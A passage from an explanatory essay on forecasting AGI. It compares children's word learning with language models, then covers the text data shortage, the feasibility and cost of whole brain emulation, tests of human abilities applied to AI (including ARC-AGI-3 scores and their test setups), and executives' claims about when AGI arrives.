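Frank (2026) suggests a more specific difference in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, which analysed repeated reports from the parents of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to the child's age raised to a power. A power of 1 would mean that each hour of listening adds the same amount to the odds.

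The estimated powers were between 10.6 and 13.3. At a power of 11, the odds of saying a word rise about 24-fold between 18 and 24 months, since (24/18)^11 is about 24. At a power of 1, they would rise by only a third. Frank then trained networks on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a child hears by age three, and found powers close to 1.

Children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, which may explain some of the acceleration. Children also *learn to learn*, using the words and grammar they already know to work out what new words mean. Frank can't separate these causes, because the study fits a statistical model to parents' reports and includes no experiments on children. If learning to learn matters, developers may be able to reproduce it without copying how a brain matures.

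Large language models do something similar through *in-context learning*, in which a trained model picks up a new task from instructions or examples in its prompt. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM's data was too limited for this ability to develop reliably. They cite earlier work in which the network mechanism behind this ability formed only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is about 20 to 40 times the BabyLM limit but less than a thousandth of V4-Pro's training data.

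### From the data gap to a date

The argument for a later date is that a machine can't match people across nearly all cognitive tasks unless it learns about as efficiently as they do, and that nobody yet knows how to build such a machine. If so, AGI has to wait for a discovery. The BabyLM results don't suggest that one is close, but they are weak evidence about how long it would take. Only 15 participants entered the 2025 round, and Frank noted in 2023 that the field had not made sample efficiency a priority because larger scale was working.

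The opposing argument is that developers can make up for poor sample efficiency with more data, practice and computing power. AlphaStar needed more StarCraft practice than a person could fit into a lifetime, but a computer could supply it. If this works for most tasks, poor sample efficiency makes AGI more expensive to build but doesn't require a new discovery.

The dispute over inborn knowledge does not settle which argument is right. Training on text might supply what evolution gives infants even if nativists are right, and if empiricists are right, general learning might still need rich data from physical and social experience, which is slow to collect. Children do show that 100 million words are enough for a learner with a human brain, body and upbringing, so intelligence does not inherently require trillions of words.

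### Running out of text

Frank warned in 2023 that developers might run out of high-quality text. GPT-3 was trained on about 500 billion tokens in 2020, and V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion six years later. That is 66 times as many, or a doubling every year. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. If training sets keep doubling every year, the largest will reach that size in about three years.

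Developers already rely on material other than web text. The training data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models, includes 5.3 terabytes of web and question-answering text and about 16 terabytes of other material, mainly mathematics, code, reasoning and planning. Some of this other material is rewritten text and synthesised tasks. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, including new synthetic data that its developers generated partly with stronger open-source models.

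Text from a stronger model mostly passes on what that model has already learnt, so it helps weaker developers catch up more than it helps the leaders advance. *Reinforcement learning*, in which a system attempts tasks and receives a score, can go further by finding solutions that nobody has written down. It works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers quickly.

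The same approach can help where records of human work are scarce. People seldom write down every step they take when using software to do a job, so there is little text for a model to learn from. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes generating large numbers of examples of such work and then letting the model practise in real and simulated environments.

The progress of AI systems since 2023 supports the argument for substitution. By February 2026 they were approaching tasks that take people a day, although networks trained on as much language as a child receives had barely improved. AI systems evidently didn't need human sample efficiency to get that far. They may still need it for work in which each attempt takes months or only an experienced person can judge the result, such as running a company, because developers can't easily generate millions of attempts.

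### Learning on the job

People also keep learning after their education ends. A model can learn after training within its *context*, the text it can use at once. V4-Pro's context holds a million tokens, or about 770,000 words, which is less than a child in a talkative home may hear in a month. In-context learning doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model loses what it has learnt when the text is removed, unless someone saves notes or uses the material for further training.

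An employee who takes in a million words a month would fill V4-Pro's context about 78 times in five years. Most of those words have nothing to do with the job, and good notes might preserve the rest. If notes and periodic retraining are enough for most work, this limitation gives forecasters little reason to expect AGI later. If some skills can't be written down and a machine has to acquire them from a few experiences, developers still need to find a better way for machines to learn, and the studies of children don't show how long that will take.

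## Copying a brain instead of understanding it

Nobody knows how a child's brain learns so much from so little, but engineers who could copy a brain might not need to know. *Whole brain emulation* means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and building a computer model that behaves like the original. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, described this as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". A working emulation of a competent adult would be an AGI, whether or not it was conscious.

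If emulation is possible, AGI should arrive no later than the technology for copying brains, even if AI researchers never find out how intelligence works. Emulation therefore gave forecasters a latest date for AGI. Progress toward emulation also looked easier to track. In their roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) pointed out that emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success.

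An emulation reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, while a simulation may reproduce only the behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if you asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make up an answer. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

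To build an emulation, researchers need an inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules for how each part changes. They don't need to know why the arrangement produces thought. Suppose rhythms in the activity of many neurons help bind ideas together. If the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, an accurate model will produce them even if the programmers don't know about them.

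Brain emulation works only if details below some level don't matter, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call *scale separation*. For example, a program that emulates an old computer has to reproduce the bits in the computer's memory but not the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids have no such cut-off, and if brains don't either, emulation isn't feasible. The consensus at a 2007 workshop in Oxford was that the cut-off lies somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Zanichelli and colleagues still regard the question as unresolved.

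### Scan, translate, simulate

*Scanning* destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope that can show individual synapses. The images show the shapes of cells but little about their molecules, such as which chemical a synapse releases and which receptors detect it. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve the synapses, and labels on chosen proteins stay attached. Most of the remaining work in scanning is engineering, but researchers also have to find out which molecules to label.

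*Translation* turns the images into a working model. Software traces each fibre from slice to slice, finds the synapses and identifies cell types. The model then needs numbers for how strongly each synapse affects the next neuron, how quickly that effect builds up and fades, and how the synapse changes with use. Images give only indirect evidence of these. When Cook and colleagues remapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* in 2019, they estimated each synapse's strength from how many consecutive slices it spanned. But strength also depends on molecules that electron microscopes mostly don't show, and a still image can't show how a synapse changes with use.

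Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate individual neurons in the same worm's head and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't spread as expected from the wiring, because neurons also influence each other through chemicals that act outside synapses.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose working out how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can map a nervous system and also record its activity, and then applying the result to larger brains. Very few datasets contain both the map and the recordings. Many different settings of a model can fit the same recorded activity, so experimenters often also have to stimulate neurons and observe the effects. Copying a brain therefore requires some theory of neurons and synapses, though not a theory of intelligence, as Sandberg and Bostrom accepted in 2008.

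A group called Aspirational Neuroscience offers a $100,000 prize for reading a single non-trivial memory from a static map of an animal's synapses. The prize, described in the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 227 Decoding Memories*, is one small test of progress.

*Simulation* requires a computer that can run the model, and a simulated body and surroundings for the brain to sense and control. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10^14 FLOP/s, which one modern chip can supply. Memory is again the tighter limit, because the model needs 1 to 2 terabytes, four to seven times the 288 gigabytes on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip.

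### From the worm to the mouse

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 300 neurons. In 1986 White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, or *connectome*, with about 5,000 chemical synapses. The project took 15 years, and the researchers traced neurons by hand on printed images with coloured pens. Four decades later, nobody has faithfully emulated the worm.

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, made one of the most comprehensive attempts to simulate a worm. Its model can move, but unlike real worms, it doesn't yet follow chemical trails, seek out a preferred temperature or learn. The wiring diagram didn't include the neurons' electrical properties. Researchers had measured only a few of the relevant ion channels, the pores that carry current through a cell's membrane, so the modellers had to borrow values from other species. A 2024 model, BAAIWorm, does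 better, combining simple sensory responses with the worm's zigzag movement.

The worm's history is good evidence that a wiring diagram isn't enough by itself, but weaker evidence against emulation in general, because nobody has collected the rest of the data. Even in this tiny animal, typical recordings of the whole head cover only about half the neurons. Still, progress has been slower than Sandberg and Bostrom's view in 2008 suggests, since they saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate.

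Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Researchers published a complete connectome of an adult female's brain in 2024 and one of a male's brain and nerve cord in 2025. Models built from the whole brain's wiring have correctly predicted how neurons respond in circuits for feeding and grooming. So researchers can infer a good deal about function from wiring, at least in the fly. But these behaviours are inborn, and predicting them doesn't show that a model would keep what a particular fly had learnt, or that the model could go on learning.

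Maps and recordings cover much less of larger brains:

| Animal | Neurons | Most complete synapse map by late 2025 | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Whole nervous system, in several animals | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain, in both sexes | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Very small samples, in patients |

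The mouse sample comes from the visual cortex and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The human sample contains about 16,000 neurons, but people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of them.

Brain mapping can in principle keep scaling up, because preserved tissue can be imaged over several years. Brain activity has to be recorded while the animal is alive, so recording can't scale up in the same way. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a human brain would therefore have to infer most of its function from its structure.

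### What it costs to trace a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100. At that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The price per neuron fell 165-fold in about 39 years. If it kept falling at that average rate, a human connectome would cost $10 billion in about 2077 and $1 billion in about 2094. These projections are rough, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace, and because the methods have recently improved quickly.

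Much of the recent improvement comes from AI. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, for mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million. Paying people to correct the software's tracing errors would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, more than 95 percent of the total.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI methods have cut key error rates at least tenfold, so checking now costs about as much as imaging. Their claim covers volumes of about a cubic millimetre. If it also held for a whole mouse brain, the Wellcome estimate would fall to $400–600 million, or $6–9 per neuron. At the same price per neuron, a human brain would still cost at least $490 billion.

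### The dated forecasts

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when computers would be fast enough for brain emulation, not when emulation would arrive. For a model that includes the electrical state of each part of a neuron, they calculated that $1 million would buy enough computing power by 2033 if supercomputer trends continued, or by 2068 on the slower trend for ordinary computers. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if this level of detail is enough.

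The faster trend proved too optimistic. It implied that $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s by 2019, enough for a simpler model of spiking neurons. At the 2020 price of a V100 chip, the same money bought about 10^16 FLOP/s.

The estimate of a roughly 50 percent chance of brain emulation by 2064 comes from Sandberg (2014), *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, though Sarma and colleagues credit it to the earlier roadmap. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, drawing at random the level of detail required, the budget, the future price of computing, and the time needed for scanning and neuroscience. In each scenario, emulation arrived when the last requirement was met. Half the arrivals came before 2064, a quarter before 2053, and 2.4 percent before 2040.

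These percentages assume that emulation eventually arrives. In a fifth of the scenarios, computers never became powerful enough, and including those reduces the chance of emulation by 2064 to 40 percent. An earlier version used different data on computing prices and gave a median arrival year of 2059, but emulation never arrived in 51 percent of its scenarios, so the overall chance by 2059 was about 25 percent. In *Computing cost floor soon*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the assumption that computing costs would soon stop falling.

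Sandberg warned that the inputs were largely his own guesses. Computing power was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of the successful scenarios, and neuroscience in 35 percent. The overview of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* instead identifies a lack of experimental data as the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms. If that is right, the 2064 estimate depends too much on the price of computers and too little on how hard it is to infer function from structure.

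Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). In 2024 they emailed researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory, and people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference. They received responses from 33 of the memory researchers (a 12 percent response rate) and 279 of the conference group (7 percent). Of these 312 respondents, 230 completed the survey.

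The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour would be indistinguishable from the original's. For each species, respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated at least one member. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
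| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The date of 2125 is less precise than it looks, because respondents chose from a list that went from 2095 to 2125 to 2150. Response rates were also low, so the sample may not represent neuroscientists in general.

Other answers help to explain the late dates. About 70 percent of respondents agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in its connections and their strengths, but respondents disagreed on how much finer detail matters. They gave a median probability of 40 percent that scientists could in theory use a preserved brain and recordings of other animals of the same species to build an emulation with the original animal's memories. The median rose to 62 percent when the recordings were from the same animal.

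Some people in the field expect faster progress than the surveyed neuroscientists, who didn't expect an emulation of even the 300-neuron worm until 2045. The overview of the 2025 report describes faithful emulation of brains with fewer than a million neurons as increasingly plausible, potentially within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. The Allen Institute, which took part in the report, published an article, *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, that puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

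The survey's standard is also stricter than AGI requires. A model of a typical human brain that could learn and reason would be enough, even if it had none of the scanned person's memories. Researchers could perhaps build such a model earlier than a faithful copy, although they would have to teach it.

### Does emulation still set a latest date?

Brain emulation now has little effect on the central estimates of most AGI forecasts, because it is expected later than AGI. Even the 2064 estimate for emulation is later than the AI researchers' median of 2047 for AGI and the compute-based forecasts for the 2030s. The neuroscientists' median for emulation is 2125.

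Brain emulation can still matter to someone who thinks current AI methods may fail. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that machine learning will not have produced AGI by 2125. If emulation independently has a 50 percent chance of arriving by then, the chance of having no AGI falls to 10 percent. This is a reason not to put too much probability on "never", but a weak one, because the 50 percent estimate is so uncertain.

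The two routes also aren't fully independent. Machine learning does most of the tracing needed for emulation, even though Sarma and colleagues describe emulation as an alternative to machine learning. If AI progress halted, the existing tools would remain, but costs might fall more slowly. Emulation also requires a discovery about how structure determines function, which could take as long as whatever discovery AI researchers were missing. And the work needs far more people and money than it has. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

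More capable AI could make brain emulation possible sooner by tracing neurons, fitting models to recordings and planning experiments. It would have more trouble speeding up the physical work. The Wellcome plan for a mouse brain needed 20 electron microscopes for about five years. A human brain imaged at the same resolution would produce 2,000 to 2,800 times as much data, so finishing in five years would take at least 40,000 of the same microscopes, or much faster ones. AI might help design faster microscopes, but people or robots would still have to build them, and experiments on living animals take time.

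An AI system that could do most of this research by itself would already be close to AGI, so the emulation it made possible would probably not be the first AGI. In line with this, the recent memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and whether it could reduce the risks of the AI transition.

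Emulation could still come first if AI became very good at tracing neurons and fitting models but remained unable to do something people do easily, such as learning a job from a few months' experience. Such AI could speed up brain copying without being AGI, and the copies, or what researchers learnt from building them, might supply the missing ability.

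## Using tests of human abilities to measure the remaining distance

Saying that AI lacks a particular ability, such as learning a job from a few months' experience, assumes a list of the abilities general intelligence needs. Psychologists have been compiling lists of human abilities for over a century. If a machine passes tests for most of the abilities on such a list, forecasters can use the tests it fails to estimate roughly how far away AGI is.

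To build a list of human abilities, psychologists give many people many different tests and calculate how closely the scores on each pair of tests are correlated. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, but some pairs are more closely related. For example, someone with a large vocabulary is more likely to know a lot of history than to be good at rotating shapes in their head. *Factor analysis*, a statistical method, finds a small number of underlying abilities that would explain these patterns.

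The *Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory* draws on many such studies to arrange mental abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Nearly all major intelligence tests now follow the theory, so researchers have many tests they can adapt for machines.

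### Ten components of equal weight

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used the theory to create a score for machines. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They left out six physical or sensory abilities and divided the rest into ten components, each worth 10 percent of the total.

| Component | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
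|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met the day before | 0 | 0 |
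| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, write and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

About half of GPT-5's total comes from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, where it scored 29 out of 30 points. Its lowest score is zero, for storing new long-term memories, where GPT-4 also scored zero. Its next lowest score is three, for speed. GPT-5 reads, writes and does arithmetic quickly, but it scored nothing for reaction time or for moving a pointer. Neither model earned any of the four points for avoiding made-up facts.

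Developers often work around such weaknesses by giving a model a long context in place of a lasting memory, or a search engine in place of reliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that people who mistake them for broad ability may misjudge when AGI will arrive. They argue that relying on a long context takes a lot of computation and fails for tasks that build on days or weeks of experience.

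The scores depend more on the grader's judgement than scores on an ordinary intelligence test do. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and people decide whether a system can do them, so two graders may give the same system different totals. A score of 100 percent requires mastery of all ten components, which most people with a degree don't have.

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year. In August 2026, the project's web page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published total of 57 percent is for a model that is now several generations out of date.

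### What an average can hide

Suppose one system scores 100 percent on nine components and zero on storing memories, while another scores 80 percent on all ten. The first has the higher total, 90 percent compared with 80, but the second is probably closer to being able to do an office job. If you explain a new filing system to both on Monday, you will have to explain it to the first again on Tuesday and every day after that. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar warning and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

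Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a stricter way to average. An ordinary average lets a strength in one component make up for a weakness in another. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so one zero makes the whole result zero. Both are cases of a general formula for the scores s1 to s10:

average = ((s1^p + s2^p + ... + s10^p) / 10)^(1/p)

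When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at -1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati's measure is the mean of the results for all values of p from -1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 percent and GPT-5 scores 24 percent.

The stricter averages are very sensitive to the lowest score. Fourati gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent, which is above zero only because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30 percent, its ordinary average would rise by 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 54 percent.

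The choice of average also affects any date forecast from the scores. OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-5 about 29 months apart. If the ordinary total kept rising by 30 points every 29 months, it would reach 100 percent in early 2029. Fourati's score rose by 17 points over the same period, and at that rate it would reach 100 percent in about 2036. Two models are far too few for a real forecast, but the seven-year difference comes entirely from using different averages of the same ten scores.

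### DeepMind's profile

In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework that lists ten faculties but does not combine them into a total score. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

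Evaluators would give a system a range of tasks for each faculty and keep the tasks private, so that developers couldn't train on them. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of people representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). For each faculty, they would report the percentage of these people the system outperforms.

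A system might outperform 99 percent of people at reasoning but only 20 percent at social cognition. Burnell and colleagues would expect it to struggle with some real work, however good its other results were. A system that scored above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations.

The framework deliberately covers what a system can do and leaves open how it does it, which is the level of the task in Marr's terms. For example, Burnell and colleagues ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time. They don't separate short-term from long-term memory, as psychologists do, because that distinction may be specific to brains. They would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so a system that kept excellent notes might do well on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat the notes as a workaround. Burnell and colleagues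 recognise that a system that searches the internet for a historical date hasn't shown that it remembers the date.

The paper profiles three hypothetical systems but no real ones. It reports large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public contest to build the missing tests. The gap in tests of learning is a particular problem for forecasters, because many of them think that learning from experience is what current systems most lack.

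### Learning a game without instructions

A system could do well on both lists because its developers trained it on similar tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with fixing their ten components in advance, which prevents developers from counting only the tests their system passes. But it points out that their definition doesn't require a system to cope with new conditions, which is different from covering many subjects.

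Chollet avoids this problem by measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this standard, a child who plays chess decently after fifty games is more intelligent than a program that needed millions, even if the program always wins.

His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) tests this with puzzles that require little background knowledge. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 simple games without instructions. Players have to work out the goal and what the controls do, and they score higher if they use fewer actions.

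ARC Prize's *Results*, a table kept by the foundation that runs the tests, lists these scores from November 2026:

| Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

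The last row shows that a model can be good at working out rules from examples but almost unable to do so when it has to find the examples itself.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.50 percent, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the leading models of May 2026 failed. They identified that a button rotated an object but not what the rotation was for, or they treated a new game as Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes they won a level by luck and applied a wrong theory of the game to the next level. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent, nearly four times the previous record, according to The Decoder. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard test and 99.9 percent in a different setup.

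The setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that in the standard test, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's own adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that these two features tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 also used an adapter to get its perfect score. The change of setup explains part of the rise since March, but even in the standard test the best score rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in about six months.

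ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

This is strong evidence that AI can learn unfamiliar rules from little experience, but it doesn't fully meet Chollet's standard. The comparison counts only the actions taken within a game, not the enormous amount of training a model like Astra receives beforehand, which is where children are far more efficient. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

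Cheaper systems have improved almost as quickly on the older puzzles. ARC Prize runs a yearly contest for open-source programs that work offline. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85 percent, which nobody had done before. The winner of the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56 percent.

### Turning a list into a date

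To get a date from a list of missing abilities, a forecaster has to estimate how long each one will take and whether they depend on the same discoveries, because AGI arrives only when the last of them does. Suppose three abilities are missing and each has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2029. If they depend on unrelated discoveries, the chance of having all three by then is 0.5 x 0.5 x 0.5, or 12.5 percent. If a single advance would supply all three, the chance is 50 percent.

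Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* collects statements about AGI that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made in several interviews. In April 2026 he named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems that researchers still had to solve. He estimated in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, in May 2026 that it would arrive around 2030, and in October that it would arrive in 2028 or 2029. The late end of his range moved from about 2035 to 2029 in ten months.

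Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It doesn't report that Hassabis considered any of the three problems solved, or how long he expected each to take, so readers can't check how he got from those problems to his date. He also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously.

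In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Gary Marcus contrasts the spring estimate of about 2030 with what Hassabis said in January 2026, when he still expected AGI to take five to ten years. Hassabis then defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of people, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. He also wanted it to match the physical skill of athletes. He described current systems as "nowhere near" this standard. Marcus agrees with Hassabis's January view and predicts that AGI won't arrive this decade.

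Marcus is right that Hassabis's forecasts are inconsistent. A system that learned continually, remembered well and reasoned reliably might still be unable to invent relativity, so Hassabis's date may have moved partly because he had an easier goal in mind. But the January standard is far stricter than most definitions of AGI, and almost no one would meet it. Marcus also doesn't estimate how fast the missing abilities will improve. His reply is therefore a stronger objection to the consistency of Hassabis's forecasts than to the date of 2028 or 2029 for a machine that performs about as well as ordinary people.

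### Does a list of human abilities fit a machine?

Factor analysis identifies the ways in which people differ, so an ability that everyone has to about the same degree doesn't appear as a factor. Psychologists have had little reason to test whether people can pursue a goal over several weeks, for example, because almost any adult can, but a machine might not be able to. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out autonomous agency, the ability to act independently towards goals.

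A machine may also have one ability but lack another that usually goes with it in people. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but scored below 8 percent on games that untrained people can solve. We would normally assume that a person who could prove the conjecture could also solve the games. A forecaster therefore has to test each of a machine's abilities separately, and can't be sure of testing all the ones that matter.

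The opposite mistake is to require abilities that a machine doesn't need. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to artificial systems. They leave processing speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks, while Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total score. Without it, GPT-5 would have scored 60 percent on their test instead of 57, so including speed made little difference.

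Memory matters much more. Astra's results with the adapter show that preserved reasoning and condensed histories can substitute for lasting memory for the length of a game. If they can also do so over months of work, the score of zero for storing memories overstates the distance to AGI. If they can't, another method is needed, and researchers disagree about whether it would have to come from the study of brains.

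Gaps also close at very uneven rates. In May 2026 the best models scored under half a percent on ARC-AGI-3, and the remaining gap closed in about four months, when a forecaster could reasonably have expected it to last for years. By contrast, the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while the total score more than doubled. A list can help forecasters see which problems remain, but past scores on one item are a poor guide to how long another will take.

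### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence, which would mean that no distance remains. In their view, general intelligence means competence across many domains and doesn't require perfection or mastery of everything. No person excels in every field, they argue, so it would be unfair to demand that of a machine.

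DeepMind's framework illustrates their point. By definition, half of the human sample falls below the median in any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be higher, but most people would still fail a test that required above-median scores in all ten.

This argument is less convincing when a system has almost none of an ability that nearly everyone has. We wouldn't say that a person who can't form new memories had lost their general intelligence, but they couldn't do most jobs without a great deal of help. Chen and his co-authors have a good case that AI deserves to be called intelligent. The missing abilities still matter, though, for forecasting when machines will perform about as well as people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

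Business leaders who say that AGI is here or close often use an undemanding definition. R&D World reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, said AGI had been achieved, meaning an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to believing that AGI had arrived, and expected an uneven form of it within a couple of years. Hassabis answered "absolutely not" when an interviewer asked him in January whether the world had already passed AGI.

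Marcus argues that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, so intelligence should not be treated as a single thing that one method can supply. He also argues that language models fail on problems unlike those in their training data. The ARC-AGI-3 results count against the second claim, at least for games with clear rules.

Success on such games may not carry over to other work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if someone can check the answer reliably, as a computer can check a proof or a move in a game. Choosing which research problem is worth five years of work is open-ended, because experts may disagree about the choice even after the work is done.

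Tests of ability mostly consist of tasks whose answers graders can check, and these are also the easiest tasks to train systems on. Test scores are therefore likely to rise faster than performance on open-ended work, and a forecaster who relies on them may expect AGI too soon. To measure this error, researchers would have to give people and machines the same long projects and have experts judge the results, which takes far longer than scoring a test.

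## Whether AI has needed an understanding of the brain

If AI systems still lack something people have, such as the ability to learn a job from experience, forecasters have to guess where the missing method will come from. Some think engineers must first find out how the brain produces the ability, and others think engineers can keep finding their own methods. Both sides appeal to the history of AI. For each big advance, we can ask where the idea came from and whether engineers would have found it without brain science.

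### Model neurons and perceptrons

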